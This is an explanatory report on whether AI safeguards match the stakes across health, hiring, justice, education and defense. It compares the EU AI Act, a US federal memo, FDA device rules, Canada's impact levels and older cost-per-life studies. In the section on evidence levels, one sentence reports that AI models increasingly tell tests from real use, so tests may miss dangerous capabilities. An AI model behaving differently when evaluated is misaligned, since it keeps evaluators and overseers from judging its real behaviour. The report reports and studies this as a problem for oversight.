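# Do AI Safeguards Match the Stakes? Comparing Health, Justice, Hiring, Education and Defense

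## What does it mean for safeguards to match the stakes?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to flag possible tumors on scans, and employers use it to rank job applicants. Both kinds of software make mistakes, and governments increasingly promise more protection where those mistakes could do more harm. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers with different duties. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, in *Risk levels*, summarizes the approach as stricter regulation for riskier applications. The governments behind the *International AI Safety Report* started the series so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of AI risks, according to its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

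Checking whether safeguards match the stakes in practice requires a measure of the harm each system could do, a measure of the safeguards on it, and a rule for comparing the two. No published study appears to have done all of this across sectors.

Most people would probably want harder tests for the scan software than for the ranking software, because a missed tumor can kill. But ranking software may handle far more cases. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit, job applicants allege that the software company Workday's screening tools discriminate by age, race and disability. One of these tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and labels the match "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats Workday's own figure of 1.1 billion applications rejected through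 its platform since September 2020, which the court called a rough estimate. Employers can switch off the AI features, so AI presumably scored only some of those applications. The discrimination claims also remain unproven. A June 2026 ruling let most of them proceed without deciding the merits, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris.

Some invented figures show why volume matters. If scan software reads a million scans a year and one reading in 50,000 leads to an avoidable death, 20 people die. If ranking software scores 100 million job applications and wrongly ranks one in 1,000 too low to be considered, applicants lose 100,000 chances at a job. Which is worse depends on how we weigh very different harms against each other, which is a hard problem.

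### The basic terms

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent, catch or repair harm from an AI system. Safeguards come in four types.

| Type | Meaning | Scan software | Ranking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Checks on accuracy, safety and bias before use | Trying the software on scans with known diagnoses | Comparing the scores of similar applicants of different ages |
| Review | Examination of the system by an independent body, or of single outputs by a person able to overrule them | A radiologist rereads the scans that the software cleared | A recruiter reads low-ranked applications |
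| Redress | Ways for an affected person to learn of a decision, contest it and have the harm repaired | A patient learns that software misread a scan and claims compensation | An applicant learns that software scored the application and asks for a fresh decision |
| Monitoring | Checks on performance and harm once the system is in use | A hospital counts cancers that the software missed | An employer tracks rejection rates by age group |

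Safeguard intensity is how much testing, review, redress and monitoring a system receives, scored on a stated scale.

On the other side of the comparison, severity is how bad a harm is for those it befalls, including how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments that automate decisions, asks about both duration and reversibility. Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could occur, such as scans read or applications scored. The stakes are the harm a system could do without AI-specific safeguards. In the simplest case,

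stakes = severity × probability of harm per occasion × exposure,

summed over the different harms a system can cause.

Official definitions of risk come close to this. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. Neither definition names exposure separately, and leaving it out can change the assessment. If the scan software reads ten million scans instead of one million, the risk to each patient stays the same, but the expected deaths rise from 20 to 200.

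Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working.

### Judging the stakes as if the safeguards were absent

An AI system may have few recorded incidents, meaning events in which it caused or nearly caused harm, either because it is harmless or because it is well guarded. Suppose a hospital has a second radiologist check every scan that the software cleared, and patients come to almost no harm. An analyst who judged the stakes by that low harm would conclude that the system needs little protection. The hospital might then drop the second reading, and patients would die of conditions the second radiologist would have caught.

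Some regulators already ask people to judge a system's risk before adding new safeguards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks medical device makers to send more software documentation when a software failure could probably cause death or serious injury. Under the FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), makers should judge that danger before putting any risk controls in place. Australia's guidance for government AI projects, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, separates "inherent risk," the level before new controls, from the residual risk after them. It tells officials to choose the higher rating when they are unsure.

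The Canadian questionnaire separates stakes from safeguards less cleanly. It gives each project a raw impact score of up to 169 points and a separate mitigation score of up to 77. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the formula takes 15% off the impact score. A project with 90 impact points (53%) would be at Level III, "high impact." With enough mitigation to earn the deduction, it would drop to 76.5 points (45%) and Level II, where some requirements are lighter. The deduction may encourage departments to plan safeguards early, but it makes the measure of stakes depend partly on those safeguards. A study that used Canadian data would do better to use the raw impact score.

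"Without safeguards" also needs a baseline, because every system operates with some protection already in place. The Australian definition of inherent risk assumes that existing standard controls remain. The FDA similarly treats ordinary medical practice as background in its example of a test for human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer. The test belongs to the agency's highest-risk device class, but the example puts its software at the lower documentation level, partly because doctors have other ways to find the disease and would combine the result with a patient's history and examination. A radiologist who would have read every scan anyway is also part of the background, but one whom the hospital hires to check the software is a safeguard. The line will sometimes be debatable, so a study has to state where it draws it and use the same line for every sector.

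### Order, proportion and efficiency

The word "match" can mean at least three things:

- **Order:** higher stakes always bring stronger safeguards.
- **Proportion:** safeguards rise in step with stakes, so that twice the stakes bring twice the protection.
- **Efficiency:** the last dollar of protection averts the same amount of harm in every system. Where it does not, moving money from one system to another would reduce total harm at no extra cost.

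These can lead to different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without AI-specific safeguards the scan software would do 1,600 units of harm a year and the ranking software 640. Each $1 million spent on safeguards for the scan software halves its remaining harm. The ranking software is harder to fix, so each $1 million spent on it removes only a quarter of its remaining harm. The total budget is $7 million.

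| Scan software | Ranking software | Harm left, scans | Harm left, ranking | Total harm left | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6m | $1m | 25 | 480 | 505 | Order |
| $5m | $2m | 50 | 360 | 410 | Order, proportion |
| $4m | $3m | 100 | 270 | 370 | Order, efficiency |
| $3m | $4m | 200 | 202.5 | 402.5 | None |

Spending $5 million on scans and $2 million on ranking is proportional to the stakes, at $1 million for every 320 units of harm each system could do, but it doesn't minimize total harm. The fifth million spent on scans averts only 50 units, while a third million spent on ranking would avert 90. Moving that million to ranking cuts total harm from 410 units to 370. The last million then averts 100 units in scans and 90 in ranking, which is as close to equal as whole millions allow.

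If safeguards differ in efficiency, the system with higher stakes can even need less spending. If each $1 million removed nine-tenths of the scan software's remaining harm, the best split would give it only $2 million and the ranking software $5 million, because the first $2 million would already have removed nearly all of the scan software's harm. The system with higher stakes would then have weaker protection measured by spending, but stronger protection measured by the share of harm averted (99% against about 76%). A judgment about whether higher stakes get stronger safeguards therefore means little unless it specifies whether "stronger" refers to money, effort or effect.

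The three tests also need different data. Checking order requires only ranking systems by stakes and by safeguards. Proportion requires scales on which "twice as much" makes sense, and these are hard to construct for harms such as discrimination or lost privacy. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* describes this tension in the AI Act: the word "risk" implies quantities, while risks to fundamental rights call for qualitative judgment. Efficiency requires the most data, since one has to know how much harm the next safeguard would avert. It also raises a moral problem that the other two do not. If one group's harms are expensive to prevent, an efficient allocation may leave that group with little protection, and people who believe safeguards are owed to each person will not accept lower total harm as a justification.

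Official language does not settle which meaning applies. The Bundesnetzagentur's summary describes safeguards ordered by stakes. The Government of Canada describes its requirements as "proportionate to the impact level," but there are only four levels, and a project that scores 26% faces the same level-based requirements as one that scores 50%. These requirements are therefore ordered between levels but do not vary with the score within a level.

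In EU law, proportionality has a technical sense that differs from all three meanings. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a measure must be suitable (it helps achieve a legitimate aim), necessary (no less burdensome measure works equally well) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit). They apply this to tests of general-purpose AI models and suggest starting with cheap screening tests, then moving to costlier and more realistic ones if the first results suggest danger or are inconclusive. Weighing burden against benefit resembles efficiency, but here it is done within a single case. A regulator could find every measure in health and hiring proportionate without ever asking whether the same effort would prevent more harm in the other field.

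The AI Act requires residual risk to be brought down to an acceptable level. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, connects this duty with a safety engineering rule that risk should be reduced until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If everyone used the same threshold for "grossly," efficiency would increasingly determine the level of protection. But Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion into privacy. Ebers (2024) gives several reasons to question whether the Act is truly risk-based, including its lack of a risk-benefit analysis and its limited reliance on empirical evidence.

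The most realistic test to start with is therefore whether systems with higher stakes have stronger safeguards. If a system with higher stakes has weaker safeguards than one with lower stakes, that is a reason to look closer but does not prove misallocation, because the system with higher stakes may be cheaper to make safe.

### Required, reported, performed, effective

Evidence about a safeguard can sit at four levels. For example, a bias test for software that ranks job applicants is *required* if a rule demands it and *reported* if the vendor says it exists. It is *performed* if someone ran it, which a dated record with results for each age group would show. It is *effective* if it reduced harm, for instance because the vendor found and fixed a fault and fewer older applicants then lost out unfairly.

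Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the next, and a safeguard can exist without a rule. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025, while most risk management remained voluntary. Those frameworks describe the companies' plans, so on their own they are evidence only of reported safeguards.

The FDA's documentation levels are more closely tied to performance. For higher-risk software, the agency asks for full protocols and results from tests of individual components and of how they work together. For other software, it accepts a summary of those tests, along with full results for the system as a whole. But the guidance covers what makers submit and lets them decide how to test. More detailed documentation gives the agency better evidence of testing, though a maker that submits less may have tested just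 as thoroughly.

A safeguard can be performed and still be far from effective. Mougan and colleagues point out that a test yields little information if nearly every model passes it or nearly every model fails it. Worse, Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous capability. A sector's safeguards might therefore match its stakes well on paper but badly in effect, and a comparison between sectors is only fair if it uses the same level of evidence for both. Comparing the legal requirements for medical devices with the proven results of hiring audits, for example, would tell us almost nothing.

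### Comparing systems in use

Each sector contains both trivial and grave uses, so comparing the safeguards of whole sectors, such as health and hiring, can mislead. In the FDA's examples, which cover device software with or without AI, a forehead thermometer needs the lower level of documentation, while devices that check whether a donor's blood is compatible with a recipient need the higher level. Hiring software ranges from tools that schedule interviews to tools that reject people.

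Average safeguard scores mislead when they combine trivial and grave systems. A hospital with 90 trivial systems that each score 1 and 10 grave ones that each score 9 would average 1.8. An employer whose systems are all moderately risky and all score 3 would look better protected, although the hospital has concentrated its safeguards on the systems that need them most.

Stakes are usually better judged for a particular use of a system than for the product alone, because the same software can be used for different decisions and affect different people. Even for the same kind of decision, the stakes depend on how an organization uses the software. According to Workday, its customers may enable, disable, use or ignore its features. A "low" match score affects an applicant far more at a company where recruiters read only the top of the list than at one where they read every application. US federal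 agencies similarly apply the label "high-impact AI" to uses whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The same language model can fall outside the label when it tidies up memos and inside it when officials rely on it to decide benefit claims.

This unit of analysis can miss harm that builds up across employers. Derek Mobley, the lead plaintiff against Workday, alleges that he sent more than 100 applications to companies that used its platform and was rejected every time. An analyst who examined each employer's use of the software separately would see only one unsuccessful applicant in each case. If the allegation is true, the harm is in the repeated rejections, which an analyst would find only by following the applicant or the vendor across employers.

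## How have other fields tested whether protection matches risk?

In the 1980s, US economists began to test whether safety rules were efficient, meaning that they saved lives at a reasonable cost. They divided each rule's cost by the number of deaths it would prevent, which let them compare, for example, car design rules with arsenic limits.

### Cost per life saved

Morrall (1986), in *A Review of the Record*, collected 44 rules meant to prevent deaths that US federal agencies had proposed, issued or rejected, covering cars, aircraft, consumer products, workplaces and pollution. Morrall worked at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews new rules for the White House, and started from the agencies' own forecasts but adjusted those that looked inflated. Where an agency had used its highest estimate of risk, Morrall used a middle or more reliable one, and for safety rules often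 cut the assumed effectiveness from 100% to about 50%. Morrall counted 50 avoided hospitalizations or two avoided permanent disabilities as one life saved. Morrall also discounted costs and benefits by 10% a year, so a life saved ten years from now counted for about 0.39 of a life saved today.

| Status of rule | Number | Median cost per life saved | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 26 | $2 million | $23 million |
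| Proposed | 10 | $10 million | $9.1 billion |
| Rejected | 8 | $289 million | $400 million |

Morrall's table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, lists costs in 1984 dollars ranging from $100,000 per life saved for safer steering columns to $72 billion for a proposed workplace limit on formaldehyde. Among final and proposed rules, the median cost per life saved was $500,000 for safety rules and $37.6 million for cancer rules.

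A high risk to each person did not guarantee that a rule was cost-effective. Workers exposed to arsenic faced an annual risk of death of 1.8 in 1,000, and the 1978 rule to protect them cost $92.5 million per life saved. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins addressed a risk of only 6.5 in 100 million, but so many people fly that it would save 15 lives a year, at $200,000 each.

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, gathered published estimates for 587 measures, including medical treatments, and revised them where they could to fit common definitions. They measured cost per year of life saved, so saving a 30-year-old counted for more than saving an 80-year-old. The median was $42,000 per life-year overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. Some measures saved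 more money than they cost. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, reports that the most expensive, controlling chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per life-year.

Tengs and John Graham, a co-author who called the existing allocation "statistical murder," then calculated that allocating the same money better across 185 of the measures could save 60,200 more lives a year.

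### Why the spread is disputed

Much of that money may never have been spent. Heinzerling points out that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs and Graham treated at least 59 of the others as at least partly in place. Tengs replied that experts thought companies might have taken some of these steps without a rule. That is hard to believe of controls that cost millions of dollars per life-year and bring the company little benefit. Money that isn't being spent can't be redirected to save lives, so the 60,200 figure is probably too high. It is also weak evidence about environmental rules in particular, since over half of the potential gain was in medicine and less than 2% could come from moving money between EPA programs.

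Morrall's list is less vulnerable to this objection because it separates final rules from the rest, and the final rules alone range from $100,000 to $132 million per life saved. But these are average costs, and an efficient allocation depends on the cost of saving one more life. For example, a rule on explosive grain dust has an average cost of $2.8 million per life, but most of its benefits would come from large export grain elevators and most of its costs from small country ones. Saving a life would therefore cost less than the average at large elevators and more at small ones.

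The discounting of future deaths matters even more. Morrall estimated that the arsenic rule would prevent 11.7 deaths a year. Because cancer takes decades to develop, discounting shrank that number to about 0.35, according to Heinzerling's *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998). Removing the discounting alone would lower the rule's cost per life from $92.5 million to about $2.8 million, or from 925 times that of the steering column rule to about 28 times. Heinzerling calculates that with the agencies' original risk estimates and no discounting, all but two of the rules cost less than $5 million per life, which is within the range economists commonly used for the value of a life at the time.

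Morrall, defending discounting, argues that if analysts discounted costs but not lives, a rule that saved 100 people in ten years would rank above an equally expensive rule that saved 99 people now. Donohue (1999), in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, also took the economists' side. Heinzerling answers that someone who dies of cancer in 30 years loses a whole life, though a 5% discount rate would count it as less than a quarter of one. Both positions rest on a judgment about how much future deaths matter, which data can't settle. A careful study would publish its results with and without discounting.

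Other disputes concern the underlying science. The $72 billion formaldehyde figure assumes that the rule would save one life per century. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used experiments on rats to estimate the risk. In an exchange published by the Cato Institute, a defender of the lower estimate objected that OSHA had ignored data on mice, although scientists did not agree on which animal better predicts human risk. When the estimated number of lives saved is close to zero, a small change in it can shift the cost per life by billions of dollars.

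Cost per life saved also leaves out much of what people want from regulation. Morrall counted injuries, but Heinzerling argues that the costliest rules also prevent illnesses that nobody can quantify, protect ecosystems, and serve values such as autonomy and equity. Morrall also notes that US safety statutes usually require "reasonable" or "practicable" rules, while health statutes require nearly absolute protection. Some of the gap between safety and cancer rules may therefore reflect what Congress wanted.

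Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, who favor these comparisons, argued in 1996 that reallocating spending on environmental, health and safety rules could save many lives with fewer resources. Economists who share this view can accept that the public may have good reasons to pay more to prevent a death from cancer than one from a car crash. But the public can hardly decide how much more to pay without knowing what it pays now.

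### Sampling risks at random

The cost studies could include only measures that someone had already analyzed, so they left out dangers that no one had tried to reduce, where protection might be weakest. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) avoided this problem by starting with a list of risks instead of a list of rules.

Researchers wanted to know whether Europe or the United States regulated risks earlier and more strictly. The political scientist David Vogel had argued that US rules were stricter until about 1990 and European rules afterwards. The Regulatory Review gives examples of the earlier American lead, including pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. But well-chosen examples can support almost any conclusion about which side was stricter. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013)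 lists cases in which Europe became more cautious, such as genetically modified food and climate change, and others in which the United States did, such as tobacco and fine particle pollution.

Hammitt and colleagues pooled 374 published lists and removed duplicates, leaving 2,878 distinct risks, from which they drew 100 at random. For each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules. They scored +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States and 0 for a tie or an unclear case. They then agreed on joint scores and weighted them by how confident they were.

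The average was 0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them, and neither differed significantly from zero. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. Only five risks showed the full reversal that Vogel had described. The researchers chose the cases at random, so they could not favor those that fit a theory, and they could estimate how far off their result might be.

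The scoring could still be inaccurate even though the sampling was random. The two researchers' weighted scores differed by 0.10 on average, more than the 0.06 shift toward Europe that the study found between its first and last five years. Both researchers found the same trend over time, which is some reassurance. The team scored rules as written and did not check enforcement, so the results cover only the protection that the rules require.

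Another problem is that the comparison counted every risk equally. Vogel suggested that weighting the risks by importance would reveal a larger shift toward Europe. Wiener and colleagues reply that tobacco and fine particles, arguably the deadliest risks in either side's case studies, are evidence against this. Their reply is reasonable, but it again relies on selected cases. A simple random sample can easily miss the most important risks. If ten of the 2,878 risks caused most of the harm, a sample of 100 would miss all ten about 70% of the time. A study of stakes should therefore give large risks a higher chance of selection and correct for this when it calculates averages.

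### Setting protection in advance

Engineers often work in the opposite direction. They judge how much harm a failure could do, and that determines how much protection they have to build.

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, matches protection to risk for electronic safety systems such as automatic shutdowns in factories. Engineers compare the risk of a harmful event with a tolerable level, which IEC (2022) ties to society's current values, and the gap determines how reliable the safety system has to be. The standard has four "safety integrity levels," which in many industrial processes correspond roughly to cutting risk by a factor of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, according to Analog Devices' *What are Safety Integrity Levels?*.

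One example from the equipment maker ABB concerns a fire after a distillation column ruptures. Existing protections reduce its likelihood to one in a million per year. If the operator will tolerate only one in 100 million, a new shutdown system has to cut the risk by a factor of 100. It may therefore fail no more than once in every 100 times it is needed, which corresponds to level 2.

Aviation puts more weight on severity alone. Under the software standard DO-178C, the worst plausible effect of a failure determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives its developers have to meet. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, a testing company.

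| Level | Effect of failure | Objectives | How much of the code tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

Suppose an airliner's flight control software pushes the nose down when the aircraft is flying too slowly with its nose too high. Engineers first consider what could go wrong. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that this includes the function acting wrongly or when it should not, as well as failing to work. If this software pushed the nose down just after takeoff, the aircraft could crash. The software therefore belongs at Level A, because SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software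 with DO-178C* describes a catastrophic failure as one that could involve multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft.

The level then determines which tests are required. At Level C, a single test in which the aircraft is slow and its nose is high would be enough to run the command. Level B would need a second test in which the command stays off. Level A needs at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only low speed and one with only a high nose. Together they show that each condition independently affects whether the command runs. A decision with ten conditions would need at least 11 tests at Level A but possibly only two at Level B. Someone other than the developer also has to check some of the work, which Ansys, a software company, calls verification "with independence."

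Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, so counting objectives would miss most of this difference. A score for AI safeguards could miss similar differences if it counted duties without accounting for how demanding each one is.

These levels require stricter safeguards for worse hazards, provided that engineers judge the hazards correctly, but they don't prove that the safeguards work. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and running a program for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. Developers therefore have to rely largely on evidence that they worked carefully. The levels also ignore exposure, so the same software gets the same level in a large fleet as in a small one.

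### What carries over to lost liberty and lost jobs

Random sampling carries over to AI most easily because it doesn't depend on the type of harm. Researchers would need a broad list of AI uses that includes unregulated ones. Hammitt's team spent about a year building its list and another year categorizing the risks and scoring the sample. An AI list would miss systems that organizations don't disclose.

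Cost comparisons work when the options reduce the same type of harm. Suppose a court uses software to help decide whom to jail before trial. If a second review costs $200,000 and prevents 400 days of wrongful detention, it costs $500 per day avoided. If better data costs $300,000 and prevents 300 days, it costs $1,000 per day. The review is more cost-effective, and the court can determine this without putting a price on a day in jail. Comparing the review with a hiring audit would require a common scale for jail days and lost jobs. Discounting should matter less than it did for cancer, at least for the immediate harm, because wrongful detention starts soon after the decision.

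Severity levels would carry over too. A government could, for instance, require the strictest testing for any software that helps put people in jail. The tests themselves are harder to borrow. Aviation engineers can usually specify what the software should do in each situation, but employers often disagree about who the best applicant is. Courts can't check every prediction, because nobody finds out whether a person kept in jail would have returned for trial. Software can also meet its specification and still do harm, for example if an employer asks for applicants who resemble its current staff, nearly all of whom are young.

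## What safeguards do the rules require in each sector?

Governments publish their rules, so the safeguards they require are easier to compare than the safeguards that are carried out or that work. Comparing the rules is therefore only a first check. The most developed systems for sorting AI by risk are the EU's AI Act, a US memo on federal agencies, the FDA's device rules and Canada's impact assessment.

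### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has four tiers of risk. It bans a few practices, such as predicting crimes from profiling alone. Systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights need the fullest safeguards. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly need labels. The Act sets no requirements for the rest, which made up an estimated 85% of AI systems when officials prepared the proposal, according to the European Commission.

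As the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* explains, there are two routes into the high-risk tier. One covers products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law. The other covers sensitive uses on a list called Annex III. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, the entries include software that:

- decides eligibility for public healthcare or sorts emergency patients
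- helps police judge evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend
- helps judges apply the law to the facts of a case
- filters job applications or informs promotions and dismissals
- decides school admissions, grades students or watches for cheating in exams.

Most of the European Union's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

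| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2, 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk products, including medical devices | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

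Hiring software already on the market in December 2027 can remain exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an essentially unchanged system indefinitely, while a public authority has until 2030 to comply.

Once the rules apply, makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test the system, check its data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The same duties cover software that grades exams and software that helps a judge. Makers must do more where they find greater risks, but the explicit concessions depend on company size. Small firms can file simpler technical documentation, and the omnibus extended this to many companies with up to 749 employees, even though a small firm's software can rank as many applicants as a large firm's.

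Requirements for independent review are also only loosely related to severity. According to the European Union, biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only Annex III uses that currently involve outside assessors. Makers of the other systems, including software that helps judges, assess their own products. But medical software needs an outside assessor from device class IIa upward, and the European Commission describes that class as "low to medium risk." The Act's treatment of devices may change again because the European Commission (2025) has proposed new device rules that would also amend the Act's list of product laws.

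The Act also requires makers to report serious incidents. The European Commission (2025) lists these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives makers at most 15 days to report, or ten if someone died. The limit is two days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach of people's rights, perhaps because either can affect many people at once. Makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under this article, because device law has its own reporting system for physical harm.

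On paper, the reporting duty has applied since August 2, 2026, the date listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little effect for now. The Commission had also not published its final guidance on reporting when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in the summer of 2026. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that no EU body has to combine or publish the reports.

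Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the omnibus left that exclusion unchanged. If a company sold the same image recognition software to the army and the police, the Act would apply only to the police version.

### US federal agencies

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. Its closest equivalent binds only federal agencies. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from OMB known as M-25-21, gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

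1. Test the system before use, in a way that reflects expected real-world results.
2. Assess its likely impact, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review the assessment.
3. Monitor its performance and any harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate."
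7. Let users and the public give feedback.

The memo presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. These uses include medical diagnosis, bail and parole, federal hiring, and fraud detection in government services. Agencies must follow the same seven practices for all of them or stop using the system. Software that recommends a promotion must therefore meet the same minimum requirements as software that recommends keeping someone in prison. Agencies should match their efforts to the risk, but the memo doesn't set higher requirements for the most serious uses.

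Agencies can also skip the minimum practices in some cases. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary where the law allows.

The memo mostly doesn't cover weapons. Attacks that could cause significant injury are on its list of presumed high-impact uses, but it excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons and military command. For those systems, it refers agencies to other policies, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The memo also doesn't bind courts, local police, private employers or ordinary schools, so it doesn't cover many of the US systems that most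 affect people's liberty and careers.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA divides medical devices, including software, into three classes.

| Class | Controls | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|
| I | General controls, such as registration | Usually no submission |
| II | General controls plus special ones, such as specific performance tests | 510(k) clearance |
| III | The above as relevant, plus approval of the individual device | Premarket approval |

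To get 510(k) clearance, a maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Premarket approval is stricter because the maker must give reasonable assurance, usually with clinical data, that the device itself is safe and effective. A device with no equivalent on the market starts in class III by default, but if its risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route to ask for class I or II.

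Suppose a company develops the first software to flag a certain tumor. It could submit its test results to the FDA through the De Novo route, and the agency would place the software in class II and write special controls for it. A second company could then seek 510(k) clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to the first, and a third could compare its product with the second. All three companies would have to meet the special controls, but only the first would have to justify putting this kind of software in class II.

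Requirements rise with each device class, but class is an imperfect measure of stakes because it depends partly on whether known controls can make a device reasonably safe. In 2020 the FDA moved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms from class III to class II because it judged that special controls were enough, although a missed cancer was just as dangerous as before. A study that used device class to measure stakes would therefore count some safeguards in its measures of both stakes and safeguards.

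After a device goes on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days. This applies whether or not the device contains AI.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's rules for automated decisions by federal departments are the most finely graded of these systems. A department first answers the questionnaire described earlier, which covers the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. Riskier answers earn more points, and the percentage of the maximum score determines the level. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making then sets the requirements. These are the main differences between levels in its 2023 version:

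| Level | Likely effects | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–25%) | Reversible and brief | None | Software may decide | None specified |
| II (26–50%) | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | Software may decide | None specified |
| III (51–75%) | Hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
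| IV (76–100%) | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Departments have to check data for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision at every level.

The first section's example, a project with 90 of 169 impact points, shows how much a small change in the score can matter. Suppose the project is software that assesses disability benefit claims. Answers about the project, system and algorithm add 34 points, those about the decision and its impact add another 34, and those about data add 22. The total is 53% of the possible points, or Level III, so an official has to make every final decision.

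If the department also plans enough consultation, data checks and other precautions to earn the 15% deduction, the project drops to Level II and the software is allowed to refuse claims by itself.

The precautions may be good, but they need not replace the requirements that the department can now drop. Any project with a raw score of 51% to 58% can lose the requirement for a human decision in this way. A project at 76% to 88% can fall from Level IV to Level III and avoid Treasury Board approval and the second expert. Severity should be hardest to offset in these cases, where the effects are lasting or irreversible.

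Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves but must publish the results. Researchers could therefore check whether similar projects get similar scores and how often the deduction changes a project's level.

### Similar uses on different sides of a line

A student accused of cheating can have very different protection depending on how the school used AI, even though each use could contribute to the same punishment. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* classifies software that watches an online exam and flags suspicious behavior as high-risk. If a human supervisor becomes suspicious first and asks the software to confirm it, the software is exempt because it only improves on work that a person has already done. A tool that checks homework for plagiarism falls outside the category because homework is not a supervised test.

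Hiring has similar boundaries. Software that ranks applicants is high-risk, but the European Commission exempts software that only sorts the information in résumés into a database for recruiters to search. The exemption makes sense if the software copies everything correctly, but if it misses a qualification, the applicant may never appear in a recruiter's search, which has much the same effect as a low ranking.

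Under the US memo, whether a use of AI counts as high-impact depends on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Two federal agencies could use the same software to score job applicants in different ways. One might interview only the 20 people with the highest scores. At the other, officials might read every application and treat the score as one of five factors. The first agency's use is clearly high-impact, but the second could decide that its own is not. It would have to document that decision and publish a summary, but no outsider has to verify that officials read the applications. If they mostly follow the score, their applicants face the same risk as the first agency's, with less protection.

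In the memo, Vought counts harm from AI that "merely informs" a decision among the risks of AI, and notes that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight. But an agency can avoid the minimum practices if the AI's output is one influence among several.

The EU's test is harder to avoid. The European Commission treats ranking software as high-risk even when recruiters can overrule it, because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. The exemptions do not cover systems that profile people. The second agency's software would therefore probably count as high-risk in Europe.

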